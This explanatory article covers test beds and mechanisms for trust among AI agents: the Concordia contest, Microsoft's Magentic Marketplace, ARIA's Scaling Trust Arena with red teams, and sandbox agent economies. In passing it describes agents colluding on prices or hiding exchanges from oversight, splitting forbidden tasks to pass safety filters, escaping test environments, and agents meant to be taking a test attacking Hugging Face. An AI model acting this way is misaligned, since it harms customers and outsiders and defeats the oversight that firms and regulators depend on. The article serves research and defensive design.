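Suppose the haulier and the retailer swap data every day for months. If the haulier's agent handles each delivery correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 deliveries without a mistake. The agent also knows things about its sensors that the retailer can't see, whereas both players in the prisoner's dilemma know all the payoffs. If the firms trade pallets of food instead of data, somebody has to check the lorry's contents.

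Cheats can also keep trying. If each forged file independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting past a program, a cheat that submits 20 has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A cheat that learns from its failures would need fewer attempts.

Some experiments already include one or two of these difficulties. In the study by Sajja and colleagues, caterers had shortages that their customers couldn't see, and Ng and Shen gave their saboteurs six versions of hostile instructions. Tewolde hopes to extend his comparisons to long sequences of decisions with hidden information. He is also studying whether mechanisms withstand deceptive agents, and whether stronger agents can use these mechanisms to exploit weaker ones.

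### Two earlier test beds

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The contest tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. The agents acted in simulations written in ordinary language, where a "game master" decided what happened after each attempted action. The five settings included haggling over a price, forming a state and organising collective action by workers.

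Contestants wrote the code around a language model, for example to give it a memory, but couldn't gain an advantage by paying for a better model. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked the agents on scenarios the contestants had not seen. The five best agents played each other to decide the winner.

The organisers placed each agent in two kinds of group. In "resident" scenarios, most members were copies of the contestant's agent and a few followed another strategy. This could show whether cooperation survived when cheats joined. In "visitor" scenarios, the contestant's agent was in the minority and had to recognise and adopt the others' conventions.

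Some agents had moderate success in negotiations but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. These agents ran on models available in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The contest also compared different agents under the same rules, so its results can help a developer who wants a more cooperative agent. They can't show a platform which mechanism to install, because the contest didn't compare rules with the agents kept fixed, as CoopEval did. The organisers designed every scenario so that an agent did well only by finding mutual gains, and they scored each agent by how many members of its group cooperated. The score doesn't measure whether an agent would refuse to cooperate when cooperating would harm outsiders.

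*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces Microsoft's simulated market, which is closer to ordinary commerce. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and buy. The researchers used invented customers and businesses to measure how much the two sides gained in total and how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation and bias.

Measuring total gain can reveal poor choices that look like successes to both parties. Suppose the retailer's agent can buy traffic records worth $200 to the retailer from the haulier, or records worth $160 from a rival. Sharing the records costs either seller $100. At a price of $150, both sides gain from either purchase, but the total gain is $100 with the haulier and only $60 with the rival. An agent that always chose the first seller on the list would often lose the extra $40.

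However, the total gain doesn't show how much each side gets. If the haulier's agent talks the retailer's agent into paying $190 instead of $150, the total is still $100, but the retailer's share falls from $50 to $10. A test for manipulation therefore has to measure each side's gain separately. Invented customers also can't complain that the goods were not what they wanted, so the simulation depends on how its designers describe people's preferences.

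### The idea behind Scaling Trust

ARIA, the British funder that supported Marro's project on contracts between agents, is planning a test with real goods. The test is part of Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with parties they don't trust. The programme thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing them. ARIA expects AI to reduce these costs enough that people can make deals that are not worth the trouble today.

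One of its examples is a delivery vehicle that causes 2 pence worth of pollution in a residential street. Nobody would draft a contract over 2 pence, so the council either bans vehicles or lets them all in. Suppose that using the street as a shortcut saves the driver 5 pence. After compensating the residents, the driver would still gain 3 pence. The deal is worth making if the agents can settle it for 1 penny, but not if settling it costs a pound.

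Easier negotiation does not help anyone measure the pollution, though, and a driver who can hide it has no reason to pay. ARIA recognises this problem and wants to fund research on how an agent can verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory made something as claimed.

That research belongs to one of the programme's three tracks. The same track also covers mathematical definitions of security for AI agents and ways for agents to design their own security protocols. A second track funds open-source tools that turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate with other agents, choose a suitable protocol and report back to the user. The third track is the Arena, where teams will test the tools and research against attackers.

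ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination even if the agents are "stupid" and "misaligned". This is the outside approach to cooperation, and it carries the same danger of helping agents collude. ARIA warns that agents skilled in cryptography might form cartels against people. Yet its list of abilities that could create new value includes hiding the true nature of an exchange from oversight, which two sellers fixing prices would also want to do.

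### What will happen in the Arena

The Arena, part of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. According to the programme's website, the agents will trade, pay for things, run machines and sell real goods and services. Some teams will try to make their organisations succeed, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects to open it in early 2027.

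ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which invited partners to apply in March, described a launch planned for October 2026 and proposed detailed rules. ARIA has since released an initial specification for comment, so the rules may change.

Under the proposal, anyone in the world could enter an agent. In each challenge, several agents would meet, each with a task and a security policy, such as a ban on revealing certain data. A red team would score only by making other agents break their policies. ARIA would enter its own agent and red team as a baseline. It tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes, plus £1 million for each season's grand prize.

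In one possible challenge from the thesis, agents earn points for finding the items that their private lists have in common, but lose points if any of them learns more than that. The haulier and the retailer could compare lists this way to find the roads that interest both without revealing the rest. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can do this, but the instructions would not mention it, so the agents would have to discover that they need it. In other examples, an agent must prove that a robot performed a physical action, or sell a physical product at a profit without being given a strategy.

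### Usefulness and security

ARIA proposes to report two main scores, one for completing tasks and one for keeping to the security policy. Both matter because an agent could avoid leaks by never talking to anyone, which would make it useless, or it might finish its tasks by agreeing to everything, including requests for its owner's secrets.

Suppose one agent completes 90 per cent of its deals and leaks data in 30 per cent, while another completes 60 per cent and leaks in 2 per cent. If a completed deal earns $50 and a leak costs L dollars, the first agent earns 45 − 0.3L per attempt and the second earns 30 − 0.02L. The first is better only if a leak costs less than about $54. Combining the two scores would require assuming a value for L, which differs between firms, so it is sensible to keep them separate.

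Neither score counts harm to outsiders unless the task or the policy mentions it. Two sellers' agents could agree on a high price, complete their tasks, reveal nothing they were supposed to protect, and both score well. The organisers could correct this by measuring what customers lose. One partner, Andon Labs, has relevant experience from running Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated economy that covers bargaining and collusion between agents.

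The red teams are the Arena's main advantage over the earlier test beds, because they have a reason to keep looking for weaknesses after the easy attacks have failed. But prizes can't guarantee that the teams will report everything they find. A team that discovers how to steal from a widely used payment protocol might earn more by using the attack elsewhere.

Competitors may also attack the contest itself. ARIA expects attempts to escape the test environment, steal rivals' strategies, overload the system and use false identities on the leaderboard. For example, a red team could secretly enter a weak agent under another name and collect rewards for breaking it. The Arena therefore needs a way to deal with false identities, a problem it is also meant to study.

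Realism also makes the results harder to interpret. As in real markets, computing power may be unequal: ARIA doesn't plan to guarantee equal access, though it has proposed credits and grants for smaller teams. An agent may therefore win because it uses an expensive model rather than because its protocol is safer. ARIA may repeat challenges to get statistically significant results, which is easy for a short digital exchange but slow for a business that runs for months. If it runs such an economy only once, it will struggle, as Ng and Shen did, to tell a mechanism's effect from chance.

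### How separate an agent economy should be

The Arena will sell to real customers, so its failures could harm people outside the contest. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call any set of markets in which agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". They treat its permeability, which is how much it and the ordinary economy can affect each other, as a design choice. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene.

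Their main argument for isolation is that agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. In a permeable economy, a similar crash among agents could cost people their savings. Sealing the economy would also prevent fraud between agents from costing anyone real money.

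But Tomašev and colleagues also say that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to obtain things that people want. It would also have a weakness as a test bed, because an attacker with nothing real to steal may not try very hard. Seals can also fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face.

No single firm can decide how permeable the whole economy will be. Suppose all firms would be safer if their agents traded only through controlled exchanges, but any firm could win customers by connecting its agent directly to ordinary banks. Each firm would then have reason to connect, whatever the others did. Keeping the economy isolated is therefore a social dilemma, and isolation needs regulation or another mechanism to last.

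A separate currency for agents could partly isolate ordinary markets from a crisis in the agent economy. Suppose the haulier's agent has earned credits worth $10,000, and an exchange converts at most $1,000 of them into dollars each day. If the credits crash, the limit stops agents from moving large sums into ordinary markets within minutes, which gives people time to intervene. But it doesn't protect firms that depend on income from the agent economy. If the credits lose 80 per cent of their value before the haulier can convert any, it loses $8,000 that it may have needed to pay its drivers.

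Separation could also promote fairness. Preliminary studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The auction would be fair in Dworkin's sense if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. This also requires limits on exchange, so that wealthy users can't buy extra agent currency with dollars. More capable agents might still bid more effectively, and people without an agent would need another way to take part.

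The right degree of separation may depend on the use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators might require agents for high-risk sectors to pass tests in a sealed environment first, and let agents for low-risk sectors skip that step.

### A mechanism card for escrow

To use a result from any test bed, a designer has to know which version of the mechanism it applies to. Tewolde proposes mechanism cards, based on the model cards in which AI companies summarise a model's purpose, evaluation and limits. A mechanism card would list the mechanism's requirements, formal guarantees and known failures, along with the version tested and how well it performed.

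The card below is for the escrow service in the earlier example, where the haulier sells traffic records for $150 and gives up $100 by sharing them. The test results are imaginary.

| Entry | Escrow for weekly data sales |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Both firms accept the judge in advance, the buyer deposits the price, and the judge has independent traffic counts |
| Guarantee | A selfish seller earns more from real files if the judge detects over two thirds of worthless ones |
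| Version tested | One judge model, no seller's deposit, a $20 filing fee for buyers |
| Performance | The judge caught 160 of 200 worthless files and rejected 20 of 200 good ones |
| Observed failure | After a red team had improved its forgeries for four weeks, the judge caught only 110 of 200 |
| Losses not covered | Anything above the price, such as food that spoils because of false records |

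Honest selling earns more than cheating at the detection rate in the first test, as in the earlier example. But the judge misses 45 per cent of the improved forgeries, so cheating then brings in $67.50 on average, more than the $50 from an honest sale. The theorem behind the guarantee is still correct, but its condition no longer holds. A designer could restore the incentive by requiring a $32 deposit from the seller, since 0.55 × $182 is just over $100. This new version would need its own test, because sellers without spare money might leave.

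A company that sells an escrow service has a reason to leave failures off its card, so the cards would be more credible if independent testers supplied the results. But cheats can learn from a published failure which attack works. As a compromise, ARIA's thesis proposes making Arena results public by default after 60 days while allowing vulnerabilities to remain under embargo.

### What the 2026 funding call asks for

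On 11 June 2026, four organisations invited researchers to study the risks of large populations of agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, offered grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million. Applications closed on 9 August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, concentrates on testing and strengthening protocols already in use, such as A2A. The agenda says these protocols tend to put usefulness before security. The funders think attempts to replace established protocols are less likely to succeed, because each new user makes a protocol harder to abandon. The slow repair of the Border Gateway Protocol supports their concern about lock-in, but also suggests that some flaws may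 be hard to fix once everybody depends on the design.

The call's question on identity is how a platform should update or revoke an agent's credentials when its owner can copy, modify or merge it. The questions on reputation are what evidence a score should use and how to stop owners from gaming it. Researchers could also study how agents settle disputes, renegotiate, or end an agreement without further damage.

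The call also covers commitments that need no outside enforcer. For example, an agent could delegate to a smaller program whose code the other side can check, as in program equilibrium. Other topics are safeguards against delegates that make threats, and ways to withdraw an agent's authority so that others can verify the withdrawal.

Other tests would examine whole populations. Researchers might add a hostile minority to see whether an attack spreads from agent to agent, or check whether agents can split a forbidden task into parts that each pass a safety filter. The call also invites work on detecting collusion from partial records and on circuit breakers, which halt or slow activity when a network becomes unstable.

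Schmidt Sciences particularly emphasises test beds, because results from the other areas are hard to compare without realistic, repeatable ones. It wants them to handle many agents, reproduce the behaviour of the most advanced models, contain dangerous behaviour and let other researchers repeat the tests. These aims conflict, since running thousands of advanced agents for months is expensive. One suggestion is to use smaller models trained to imitate the advanced ones. But a small model may imitate ordinary trading well and still miss a fraud that the larger model would find, so a mechanism that works in a simulation with small models would still need testing against the advanced ones.
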